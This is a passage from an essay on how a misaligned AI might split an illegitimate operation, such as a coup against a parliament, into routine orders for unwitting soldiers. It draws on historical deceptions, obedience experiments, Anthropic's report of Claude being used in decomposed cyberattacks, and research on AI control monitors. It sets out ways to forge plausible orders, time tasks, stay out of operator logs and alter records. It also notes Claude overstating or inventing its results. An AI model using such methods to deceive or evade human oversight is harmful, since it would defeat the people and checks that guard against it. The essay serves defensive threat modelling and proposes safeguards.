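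The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which takes its figures from a once-secret personnel history. Turnover was so high that the project hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946, and he estimates that some 485,000 of them joined before the bombs fell in August 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons, had a couple of thousand employees at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Many of the others found out what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

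So secrecy rules can keep a very large workforce ignorant of its purpose for years, but they did not hide the project's existence. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had to get the money from Congress, and his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) describes how much members of Congress had noticed by February 1945. Constituents had told them about a mysterious project that employed 120,000 people and struggled to recruit more, and there were rumours of great waste. Senator Harry Truman's committee had once decided to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department had refused. Truman learned what the project was only in April 1945, after he became president.

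One congressman, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson and Groves went to see him and two colleagues. By his own account, Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project himself, and vouched for it by citing the scientists and companies involved. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected to satisfy Engel for the time being.

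The Manhattan Project also leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites more than 1,500 leak investigations from the declassified official history. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos.

None of this stopped the project, because the President had ordered it and officials could tell inquisitive congressmen that the war depended on their silence. A misaligned AI would have no such authority. It would need an honest official like Patterson, willing to vouch for work he could not describe. Such people exist in any organisation that keeps secrets, but the AI would have to keep them convinced while people like Engel asked questions. The Manhattan Project's workers are also a poor guide to what soldiers would do if they learned the truth, since most of the workers did not object to helping their country win the war.

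### The truck drivers of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian military airfields with small drones hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins. Russian drivers had brought the cabins there on ordinary trucks. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that planning took more than 18 months and that around 150 drones were smuggled into Russia. The SBU claimed to have damaged 41 aircraft, and NATO estimated that 10 to 13 were destroyed, according to Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025). A fifth truck, bound for another base, exploded on the road and killed its driver, Vasily Pytikov.

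#### How well established the drivers' ignorance is

Ukrinform's *Zelensky on Spiderweb operation* reports that President Zelensky told ABC News the drivers "didn't know anything". He would have had reason to say this to protect them even if some had known. The drivers and their families also have an obvious interest in saying it, but the details they give are believable. A colleague told Mediazona that he had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years, that they came sealed, and that he would have taken this load without hesitation. According to Lawfare, drivers who haul container freight very commonly don't know what they are carrying.

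The strongest evidence comes from Russian prosecutors, who had a strong incentive to find the men guilty. The four surviving drivers faced charges of terrorism and transporting explosives. Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anatoly Razinkin, a first deputy prosecutor general, refused to approve the indictment because investigators had found no direct evidence of guilt and too little circumstantial evidence. A court released the men on 16 September, after a year and four months in detention. Investigators still allege that the drivers belonged to the group behind the attack. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that the case remains open and the men must stay in Moscow.

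At least one driver apparently saw the drones beforehand. Vasyl Maliuk, who led the SBU during the operation, said an undercover associate had accidentally opened a cabin's roof in front of a driver. The team told the driver the drones were for monitoring wildlife and catching poachers, and paid him a bonus (UNITED24 Media's *Drunk Drivers, Near Exposure, and a Massive Strike*). RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which relays the Wall Street Journal, reports that the driver shifted the roof himself. Maliuk said the driver was 63, but none of the five drivers Mediazona identified was that age at the time, so Maliuk may have misremembered or meant somebody else.

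There is therefore good evidence that the drivers did not know they were taking part in an attack, though no court has ruled on it. Zelensky's stronger claim that they knew nothing at all doesn't fit his own security chief's account.

#### What the drivers could have noticed

The job looked normal to the drivers. Mikhail Ryumin's wife told Mediazona that his travel documents were in order. He and Pytikov had spent two months repairing the used trucks on a salary of 50,000 roubles a month, about $600. When Ryumin's truck broke down, he phoned his employer to ask for money, and the employer said he was in China.

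Militarnyi's *Truck Drivers Share Their Role in Operation Spider’s Web* cites interrogation records, published by the Russian outlet Baza, which say that someone monitored the drivers throughout the journey. But Maliuk complained that the drivers disappeared one after another and then were gone for the May holidays, which delayed the operation by about a month.

The drivers stopped cooperating as soon as they saw what they had been carrying. Ryumin telephoned his wife, who told him to call the police, and a local channel reported that truckers at a rest stop in the Irkutsk region threw stones at the drones. The drones needed only a few minutes, so this came too late. Keeping the six units cooperating in the operation against the parliament would be harder, since they would have to stay at their posts for a whole day while angry lawmakers told them what they were doing.

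### Claude as the unwitting party

People can also divide a harmful operation among AI systems. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state, but published no evidence that outsiders could check.

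The attackers' software used one instance of Claude to split each attack into small technical tasks and hand them to other instances. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Much like the engineers at the bridge, an instance that received one task was given a reasonable job and a false explanation, and could not see the rest of the operation.

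Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. The attack went undetected until Anthropic noticed its sustained activity. Anthropic could see this activity because every request went to its systems, whoever sent it and however small the task.

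#### Detecting divided tasks

Researchers call this method a decomposition attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from direct harm, in which a single message is enough to achieve the harmful aim. If the messages are c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and h is a harmful aim, then a decomposition attack is a case where

c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₖ ⊨ h

although no single cᵢ achieves h. The symbol ∪ means that someone reads the messages together, and ⊨ means that together they are enough for h. A monitor should step in once some subset of the messages satisfies this condition. It has to do so without a complete list of harmful aims, because nobody can write one in advance.

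In a harder version of the test, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the attack. In an army, the AI would not have to add harmless orders itself, because a headquarters in a capital city already sends out many genuine ones about roads, trucks and leave.

A monitor also can't score well by raising the alarm at the first message, because the benchmark requires it to flag the sequence within a set window. Defenders do get some warning, because an agent working through a divided task typically commits lesser harms, such as gaining access to passwords, several steps before the step that achieves the aim. In the parliament example, the trucks would block the avenue before any lawmaker arrived, and the military police would have a chance to complain.

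### Steps that cannot look routine

Closed roads make a parliament harder to reach, but lawmakers can still walk there or climb the fence, as they did in Seoul. The six orders might delay a session by an hour or two, which could matter if the AI needed only an hour. To keep lawmakers out, the AI would have to order soldiers to stop them at the door, and it could not justify that seventh order by citing a convoy or an inspection.

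A platoon can also guard the transmitter for weeks without suspecting anything, but an order to switch off the news during a crisis might make the soldiers suspicious. An AI with access to the transmitter's controls could cut the broadcast itself. The platoon would then only have to keep out the technicians, who would probably tell the soldiers what was wrong.

#### Timing

The six orders also have to overlap on the same day, and this is unusual enough for someone to notice. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chances of each event are as follows (the numbers are invented):

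| Event | Chance on a given day |
| --- | --- |
| The avenue is closed | 1 in 10 |
| Army trucks are parked on it | 1 in 20 |
| The bridge is closed | 1 in 50 |
| Soldiers guard the exchange | 1 in 100 |
| Soldiers guard the transmitter | 1 in 100 |
| The reserve battalion has no leave | 1 in 20 |

If the events were unrelated, soldiers would be guarding both the exchange and the transmitter on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. All six events would coincide on one day in two billion, or less than once in five million years.

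Real events are related, however. A state visit or a terrorist threat could easily produce all six at once, so an officer who saw them together should ask which event explains them, and whether anyone outside the army has heard of it, rather than conclude that there was a coup. A foreign embassy, for example, would know about a state visit.

The AI could start some of the tasks early. If infantry had been guarding the exchange since March, people would be unlikely to connect them with a road closure in May. The road closures would have to come close to the day of the operation, because a closed bridge attracts complaints within hours.

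### Whether an AI could replace the planners

A human conspiracy needs planners who know its aim, and they are often its weak point. Informers gave away both the Turkish plotters of 2016 and Wilhelm Voigt. If an AI divided the operation and sent out the orders, no human would need to know the aim, so nobody could confess, change his mind or tell a friend. The AI would have this advantage over every plotter in the historical cases.

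The Claude campaign is only partial evidence that an AI could do this. Claude divided the work and kept track of it for days, but humans started the campaign and approved its important steps. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up, so the attackers had to check its claims. A coordinator with that fault might treat the bridge as closed before the engineers had closed it. The campaign used a 2025 model, and it would be unwise to rely on later models having the same weakness.

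Planners also deal with problems during an operation. The Ukrainian handlers had to explain away an open roof, pay a bonus and wait for drivers to reappear. An AI could manage some of this by telephone, but each call would give another person a chance to question who was calling.

An AI coordinator would leave records that a human planner might not. If one model drafted all six orders, the platform's operator could find them together, much as Anthropic found the espionage campaign. An AI running on computers outside the army's control would stay out of the operator's logs, but it would still have to get its orders into the six units' message systems or persuade their officers.

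Some people could still see the whole operation. The garrison commander may receive copies of orders that affect the capital, and the city's traffic police will hear about both road closures. Armies could improve on this at little expense by naming one duty officer who sees every order for troops in the capital, whichever headquarters sent it, and has the authority to suspend them. Need-to-know rules allow this, because the officer would need to see all the orders to do the job. That officer would then be the main person the AI had to deceive, and its best method would be to send false reports of a threat that explained all the orders.

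The people in the parliament would be much harder to deceive. Lawmakers would see the trucks and the closed avenue and bridge on their way to work, without reading any of the orders. They would also know whether the parliament was expecting a state visit, and they could walk over and ask the military police about it.

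## What makes a soldier question an order

The military police on the avenue could start asking questions themselves before any lawmaker approached them. Whether they do depends partly on how much of the plan they know, which depends on how their army gives orders.

### One task, ordered two ways

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) makes mission command the Army's general approach, in which subordinates choose their own method but should understand the intent of the commander two levels up. A company commander, for example, should know the aims of both the battalion and the brigade. Commanders should write their intent themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph and deliver it in person when they can. The manual quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the war and that he drafted only the paragraph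 on intention.

Detailed command is at the other end of a scale. The manual advises tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault or a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. Commanders should also consider their troops' training, how much they trust those troops, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is.

A brigade that wanted a company to guard a telephone exchange could order it in either style.

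| | Mission order | Detailed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Keep the exchange working until 0600 on Thursday | One platoon at the front gate and one at the rear by 0500; close the north lane |
| Purpose | Residents can reach the emergency services | Not given |
| Repair crews | The company commander decides | Turn away anyone without the brigade's approval |
| Reports | When something changes | Every thirty minutes |

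Suppose the lines fail and a repair crew arrives without approval. A sergeant with the detailed order would send the crew away, and she would have done her job correctly. If she instead had the mission order and someone then told her to turn repair crews away, she would know that this defeats the purpose of guarding the exchange, and she would have a reason to call her company commander.

### Which style exposes a false order

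Under mission command, soldiers can compare an order with the intent of higher commanders, which should be consistent from one level to the next. If an AI altered only the battalion's order, that order would not match the brigade's intent, which the company commanders also know. In Seoul, Colonel Kim Moon-sang held up the helicopters because their purpose was unclear.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, made a similar judgement about a machine in 1983. As the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez recounts, his warning system reported that the United States had fired five nuclear missiles. Petrov couldn't see the fault in the system, but he knew the purpose of a first strike and reasoned that a real one would involve far more than five missiles, so he did not pass the warning on as genuine. A misaligned AI with the same knowledge would have faked hundreds of missiles.

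Mission command gets soldiers used to short orders. The U.S. Army tells commanders to leave out anything that standing procedures already cover, and it requires subordinates to use their initiative when orders no longer fit the situation. Where possible, subordinates first report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander forbids it. When high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily in July 1943, small groups didn't wait for instructions before attacking whatever German or Italian forces they found.

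Armies need soldiers who can work out the details of a brief order, but a forger would rely on them too. He could send two sentences and leave a competent company commander to plan the route, guard posts and supplies. The finished plan would look more authentic than anything the forger could have written, because the details would come from officers who know the terrain.

Soldiers under detailed command know less about the purpose of their orders, but they report back more often. If a company reports at 0500 that it has reached the exchange and the brigade never sent it there, a duty officer should notice within minutes. Frequent reporting is therefore good protection against a forged order, but not against an AI's draft that the commander has signed, because the report then matches the plan. It also fails if an AI summarises the incoming reports and leaves that one out.

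No published study appears to compare how often units under detailed command and mission command catch a false order. An army could test this during an exercise by randomly assigning battalions to each style, slipping in an order that conflicts with the brigade's intent, and recording who asks about it and how soon. Without such a test, the best guess is that detailed command is better for catching forgeries and mission command is better for catching altered drafts, provided soldiers learn the purpose of their orders.

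Soldiers may often not be told the reasons for their orders. The US Army's doctrine of Mission Command calls for commanders to explain an order's purpose. But General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said in an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis that "many in our Army find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere". War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reports that students at the college blamed overly bureaucratic procedures in the routine of life on base. An illegitimate operation inside a country would probably start with units on base, where soldiers are most used to unexplained instructions.

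### Two hospital experiments

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known experiment on obeying a distant authority, in which Charles Hofling's team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. The caller said he was Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of the nurses had met. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented, although the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation in about ten minutes.

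Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephoned order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before a hidden observer stopped them. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was.

In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The first group needed a reason to read the label, and the second needed to trust their own reading of it over the doctor's order. The nurses also said that doctors often telephoned orders and were annoyed when anyone refused, so they no longer took the broken rule as a warning.

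Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with 18 nurses, and only 2 of them prepared to give the overdose. They had changed three conditions:

- the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew
- the drug was Valium, which they also knew
- they could talk to colleagues

The researchers changed the doctor's name, the nurses' knowledge of the drug and the presence of colleagues all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The name is the least likely explanation, because a familiar name should make an order more convincing, although it also gives the nurse someone definite to call back. The other two are more likely. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise an overdose without reading the label, and a nurse with a colleague beside her can ask whether the order sounds right.

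More recent evidence suggests that having colleagues present is not enough to make people question an order. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams treated a child in cardiac emergency while an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug. Although each team's members were in the room together, 24 teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the actor emphasized hierarchy more. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could discuss the order after the doctor had hung up, which may be much easier than contradicting him to his face.

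Stanley Milgram's experiments help to separate some of these influences. An experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went all the way to 450 volts. It found that obedience was affected by the experimenter's legitimacy, consistency and distance from the participant, and by group pressure to disobey. When Milgram had the experimenter give instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully, and some pretended to give stronger shocks than they did. When two other "participants", who were actors, refused to go on, 4 people out of 40 continued to the end. No one continued to the end when two experimenters contradicted each other.

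Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, but Hofling's nurses still obeyed a doctor who called them. This is most likely because nurses routinely took instructions from doctors by telephone, whereas Milgram's volunteers had never taken instructions from a scientist that way. Soldiers are more like the nurses, since most of their orders start with someone they cannot see.

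### From hospitals to armies

The hospital experiments are small, and the first is sixty years old. Hospitals have since added pharmacists' checks and electronic orders. People still obey orders, though. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a milder version of Milgram's experiment, in which 36 of 40 people in one condition pressed every switch up to 150 volts.

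The differences between nurses and soldiers matter more than the date. A nurse who refuses risks an angry doctor and perhaps her job, while a soldier who refuses a genuine order can go to prison. Soldiers also usually receive orders from a sergeant they know and carry them out in a group. They can consult the others in the group, but everyone can see who is causing a delay.

The largest difference between soldiers and Hofling's nurses is that soldiers have less evidence to check an order against, which probably makes them worse at detecting a false one. The nurses could read the maximum dose on the drug's label. Soldiers ordered to guard a telephone exchange have no similar way to check how many exchanges a legitimate operation would guard. Colonel Doucet caught Malet in 1812 because he already knew facts that contradicted the decree, and few soldiers at a roadblock have that kind of knowledge.

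Most research on soldiers doesn't measure what makes them question an order. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US troops in 2025, and only 9% said they would obey any order. That is encouraging, but it concerns orders the soldiers already know to be illegal. What people say they would do is also a poor guide to what they do. When Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would have refused.

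The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar measured how far Belgian cadets and privates felt in control of their actions, but not whether they questioned an order. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), she asked civilians why they had obeyed orders to give another person mild shocks. The answer "for science" came up 31 times in 70, and others said that following orders was normal. Many of them, then, obeyed because they believed in the purpose. A deceived commander who sincerely explains why he wants the exchange guarded would get the same willing cooperation.

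### What it costs to ask

Whether it is worth questioning an order depends on four quantities. If p is the chance that the order is false, d the chance that asking exposes it, H the harm from obeying a false order and c the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when, roughly,

p × d × H > c

The soldier and the army would put different values into this formula. The numbers below are invented, with the harm from asking one question set at 1.

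| Whose costs count | H | c | d | Worth asking if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The army's | 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 in 800 |
| The soldier's own | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 in 4 |

If a soldier obeys a false order that nobody could have recognised as false, the law generally excuses her and the army suffers most of the damage. But if she questions a genuine order, she has to face an irritated lieutenant herself. So a soldier who thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that something is wrong will sensibly keep quiet, even though her army would want her to call to check.

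For an ordinary order, p might be 1 in 100,000, and at that level neither of them should want a call. Something about the order has to make them suspicious first. This is the main obstacle to relying on soldiers' questions, because an AI would write its orders to avoid raising suspicion.

Refusing an order outright is far riskier for a soldier than questioning it, so soldiers with doubts are more likely to ask, delay or quietly do less than the order says. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College, describes how common it is to quietly do less. An earlier army study had found that company commanders had 256 training days to complete 297 days of mandatory training, and officers routinely reported tasks as complete when they were not. An AI that sent out a routine order to set up a roadblock might therefore get a false report that it was in place,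 and plan its next step around it.

#### Blame

Armies also punish hesitation. The U.S. Army's 1941 field manual, which current doctrine still quotes, warned that "inaction and neglect of opportunities will warrant more severe censure" than an error of judgement. Current doctrine adds that a subordinate who is unsure whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, if the action fits the commander's intent. Both rules are right for a battle in which the enemy is about to escape, but they weren't written for doubts about whether an order is genuine. A lieutenant who has absorbed them may feel that phoning to check an order about a roadblock is a kind of failure.

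Hospitals put more of the blame on the person who carries out the order. Nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* said they double-checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, because they feared legal trouble if an order went wrong. In the formula, they bore more of H. But the same fear led some to hide mistakes. An army that made soldiers liable for obeying false orders would probably get more questions before an operation but fewer honest reports afterward. Lowering c would be safer, for instance by forbidding anyone to reprimand a soldier for one short call to confirm an unusual order.

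Nurses' sense of responsibility seems to matter too. In 1995 research by Alisa Krackow and Thomas Blass, described in the video journal JoVE, nurses who had refused a doctor's improper order tended to see the outcome as their own responsibility. Dr Smith had taken that responsibility away by promising to sign for the drug himself. A commander's signature can take responsibility away from a battalion in much the same way.

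#### Rank and time pressure

Rank makes questions harder to ask. Simply Psychology cites a synthesis of interviews and similar research covering 504 healthcare workers in 11 countries and regions, which found that hierarchy discouraged people from speaking up about safety. The US Army tells officers to invite views that contradict those of higher ranks. A private may believe that her own captain welcomes such views, but she has no reason to believe it of a general she has never met.

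The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The nurses in the interview study fell back on routine when the ward was busy, and Dr Smith's hurry presumably helped him get his order obeyed. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2022), Violato and colleagues tested whether a heavier mental load would make students more obedient. They put 59 trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists in a simulated emergency, with an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Thirty-eight of them challenged him directly, and those under the heavier load did so more often. These students could see the mistake happening. Hurry probably does more to prevent a challenge when someone has to look for the mistake, as with the label on the Astroten or the fourth site in an annex.

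### Fewer people to ask, and less time

AI could reduce the number of people who handle an order before it reaches a soldier. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no human could direct 10,000 soldiers one by one. He was explaining why drone swarms, which have no such limit, might fight differently, but the same reasoning applies to software that directs people. If software can plan for every squad in a brigade, the army has less need of battalion and company staffs to work out the details.

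Each of those staffs is also a chance for someone to object. If an order passes through four officers and each has a 10% chance of questioning it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If software sends the task straight from the brigade to the squad and only one person reads it on the way, the chance falls to 10%. Officers tend to trust an order that the officer above them has already let through, so these chances aren't independent and the real drop would be smaller.

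Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, explains why AI might shift decisions to senior commanders. He draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complicated systems. When problems are complex, people on the spot are usually best placed to solve them. But when each step quickly triggers the next, organisations tend to centralise control so that they can respond at once. Command systems that use AI are likely to have both features. Johnson warns of "tactical generals", senior commanders who use live information to direct small units themselves, and argues that lower-level officers with initiative will matter more as armies automate.

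Questioning an order is also more disruptive in a tightly linked system. If a company's move to the exchange sets the timing for a supply convoy and a drone patrol, a ten-minute query delays all three. Scharre fears that rival armies could compete for speed until humans have no time to intervene in combat, although he thinks this is probably decades away. Most tasks in an illegitimate operation at home would have no such urgency, but an army used to that pace might still treat a query about a roadblock as obstruction.

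Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that armed forces that adopt AI will probably need more standardised procedures and may end up with more administration than they can manage. Standard procedures make an irregular order easier to notice, but soldiers are more likely to miss one when they have too much paperwork. The US Army is also splitting its large headquarters, which are easy targets for long-range weapons, into smaller, more scattered posts, according to a DVIDS video on the Army's 2026 doctrine note. An officer in a post of five people has fewer colleagues to consult than one in a headquarters of fifty. Her situation is closer to that of Hofling's nurses, who were on duty at night with only the caller to talk to, than to that of Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

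### Software that checks orders against intent

Software could do some of the checking instead. A language model could compare every task in the order with the commander's intent at each level and flag any task that doesn't serve that intent. The Fort Polk brigade has already used an AI tool to write awkward questions about its own plan.

Suppose the brigade's intent is to keep essential services running so that residents can stay at home. A checker should flag an order to turn repair crews away from the telephone exchange, and certainly one to keep lawmakers out of parliament. It would probably pass the order to guard the exchange, since telephones are an essential service. The intent is only a paragraph long and deliberately broad enough to cover tasks the commander hasn't thought of, so an AI could fit many extra tasks under it.

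Such a checker would have real advantages over a lieutenant. It would read every annex, it wouldn't be intimidated by rank, and it would take seconds, which matters if soldiers have less time to ask. But in several situations it would share the weakness of the system that it checks:

- If a model wrote the commander's intent as well as the tasks, the two will agree. The rule that commanders write their own intent is worth keeping for this reason alone.
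- If false reports deceived the commander, his intent is sincere and the tasks really do serve it. The checker would have to examine the reports instead.
- If the same model drafts and checks, a hidden goal that led it to add the exchange could also lead it to approve the addition.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied the last problem in *AI Control* (2023), using code instead of orders. They had GPT-4 write programs, some with deliberate backdoors, and tried two kinds of monitor: an older, weaker model that they could reasonably trust, and a second copy of GPT-4. To find out whether the second copy was letting the first copy's backdoors through, they planted backdoored programs and checked that it reported them. A headquarters could do the same by planting a few false tasks each week. A capable model might recognise the planted tasks and report only those, so they would have to look like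 something the model could have written.

Even an honest checker could make soldiers less careful. Some would assume, because of automation bias, that an order without a flag is sound, and others would learn to ignore the flags after false alarms, as with voice detectors.

The checker might help most if it ran on the receiving battalion's or company's own computers and used a model from a different supplier. A lieutenant who won't call brigade to say he doubts an order could call to say his software had flagged the line about repair crews, and ask whether the commander wanted it there.

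## How long armed forces can be deceived

A soldier who has no questions about an order in the morning may have some by the afternoon, after seeing more and talking to other people. So the success of an operation that relies on deceiving soldiers depends partly on how long it takes.

| Case | How long it lasted | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malet, 1812 | About five hours | A staff officer recognised him |
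| Köpenick, 1906 | An afternoon | Voigt left with the money |
| Berlin, 20 July 1944 | A few hours | Hitler spoke to Remer by telephone |
| Operation Corona, 1943–1945 | Eighteen months, but probably minutes for each false order | The end of the war |
| Turkey, 2016 | About an hour and a half, until two corps commanders refused | Telephone calls between commanders |
| Russia, 2022 | Weeks | The order to cross the border |
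| South Korea, 2024 | About two and a half hours | Parliament's vote to end martial law |

In five of the seven cases, someone was using troops illegally, and none of those deceptions lasted a full day. Of the two longer cases, Corona could continue because the RAF started afresh each night, so no pilot had to stay deceived from one night to the next. In the other, Russian soldiers heard the false story from their real superiors, who were carrying out state policy.

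These cases don't show that armies usually see through a deception within a day. The famous deceptions are mostly ones that failed, and one that worked may still be recorded as a routine operation. Forgeries that soldiers spotted immediately are missing too. Nobody can work out a typical duration from such a sample, but at least one long deception did eventually come to light.

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

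In March 1969 President Nixon ordered B-52 bombers to attack North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral, and insisted on secrecy. The raids, called Operation Menu, lasted fourteen months. *Air War over South Vietnam*, an official Air Force history, counts 3,875 sorties (flights by one aircraft) and more than 100,000 tons of bombs. Air Force statistics listed all of these sorties as strikes on South Vietnam. They made up about one in five of the B-52 sorties listed for South Vietnam in those months.

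The false records came from a system of double reporting:

1. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, sent two requests for each raid. One went through normal channels and named a target in South Vietnam near the border, which received the usual review, a time and a mission identifier. The other went over a special link and asked for the real target in Cambodia.
2. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, approved the secret request. The bomber commander on Guam then launched the raid under the cover target's time and identifier.
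3. The bombers flew close to the cover target and on across the border, and ground radar directed the release of their bombs.
4. The radar controllers destroyed their calculations and submitted a summary of the route the bombers would have flown to the cover target. A routine message reported the hours flown, fuel burned and bombs dropped, and a secure one reported the actual strike.

The routine message was false only about the place. Supply officers needed the true figures to replace fuel and bombs, and got them.

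#### Who knew

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, suggested not telling the bomber crews where they were going. But pilots and navigators had their own instruments and would know when they were over Cambodia, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). Their commander therefore briefed them personally and told the other crew members nothing. A B-52 normally carried six men, so four were officially unwitting. Over the whole campaign, men who were supposed to think they were bombing South Vietnam filled about 15,500 crew places, though some probably guessed the truth.

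At Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, only the commander and one operations planner knew the secret. In the Pentagon, only Laird, the Joint Chiefs and a few others knew it, and nobody told the Secretary of the Air Force. Five members of Congress had heard about the raids by the summer of 1969, and Laird informed a few more.

The people being bombed also knew. North Vietnam did not protest, because it denied having troops in Cambodia. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, stayed quiet because he wanted to appear neutral. An AI that used soldiers against a parliament could not expect the lawmakers to stay quiet.

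#### How it came out

On 9 May 1969, 52 days after the first raid, William Beecher reported in the New York Times that B-52s had bombed camps and supply dumps in Cambodia. The story was correct, but the rest of the press did not pursue it, possibly because officials did not react. The FBI tapped the telephones of 17 officials but did not catch a leaker.

Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa, a base in South Vietnam. A courier brought him the real targets in a plain envelope. After each raid, he burned every paper that showed them and put the cover target's coordinates in the report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he received two bad ratings because of his misgivings. He resigned after the Air Force passed him over for promotion. In December 1972 he wrote to a senator, who forwarded the letter to Harold Hughes of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

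The committee asked the Pentagon in March 1973 for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The reply listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970. The officials who compiled it may have believed the records. If so, people inside the military still believed the false reports three years after the last raid. The committee printed monthly figures for the air war and, according to the historian Edwin Moise, was "somewhat annoyed" to discover soon afterwards that they were incomplete.

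In July, Hughes asked General George Brown, who had commanded the Air Force in Vietnam, whether there had been earlier strikes. Brown asked for a closed session and said yes. The defense secretary publicly acknowledged the raids on 16 July 1973, more than three years after they had ended.

Laird said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. TIME's *The World* describes a November 1969 memorandum, initialled by Laird, that recommended bombing cover targets as well as Cambodia to provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". General Earle Wheeler, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs, denied any intent to deceive, saying that the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. The Pentagon told Congress that people without a need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties".

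A misaligned AI would try to make its orders just as hard to tell from ordinary ones. It would lack a president's authority, however, and Menu's secrecy depended on people who knew what they were hiding and accepted that Nixon had the right to order it. But an AI that controlled the mission records could have altered them without the help of someone like Knight.

### The Algiers putsch

In April 1961 France had about 500,000 soldiers in Algeria and very few at home, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *French citizens and soldiers nonviolently defend against Algerian putsch, 1961*. President Charles de Gaulle had announced he would negotiate with the Algerian nationalists. Four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, André Zeller and Raoul Salan, set out to stop him, and paratroopers seized Algiers for them on the night of 21–22 April.

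Some officers had seen trouble coming. Mouillé, who was a gendarmerie captain at Constantine, recalls in *Alger ne répond plus !* (2023) a strange leaflet the previous winter from a new "resistance" organisation. Most soldiers, though, learned of the putsch from the radio. On 22 April the Algiers station announced that "the army" had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara (quoted in Vaïsse, *Le putsch d'Alger*, 2021). This was largely a bluff, since most of the army had done nothing, but a conscript at a distant post could not easily tell.

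Both sides then appealed to the conscripts directly. *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* recounts that the generals promised them shorter service. De Gaulle recorded a speech in uniform on 23 April that forbade every Frenchman, "and first of all every soldier", to carry out the generals' orders. Radio Monte-Carlo, which listeners could pick up in Algeria, repeated it every hour. The conscripts heard it on portable transistor radios and blocked officers who were tempted to join. Many stayed in their barracks, and some pilots flew transport aircraft to France, out of the paratroopers' reach. The putsch was over by 26 April.

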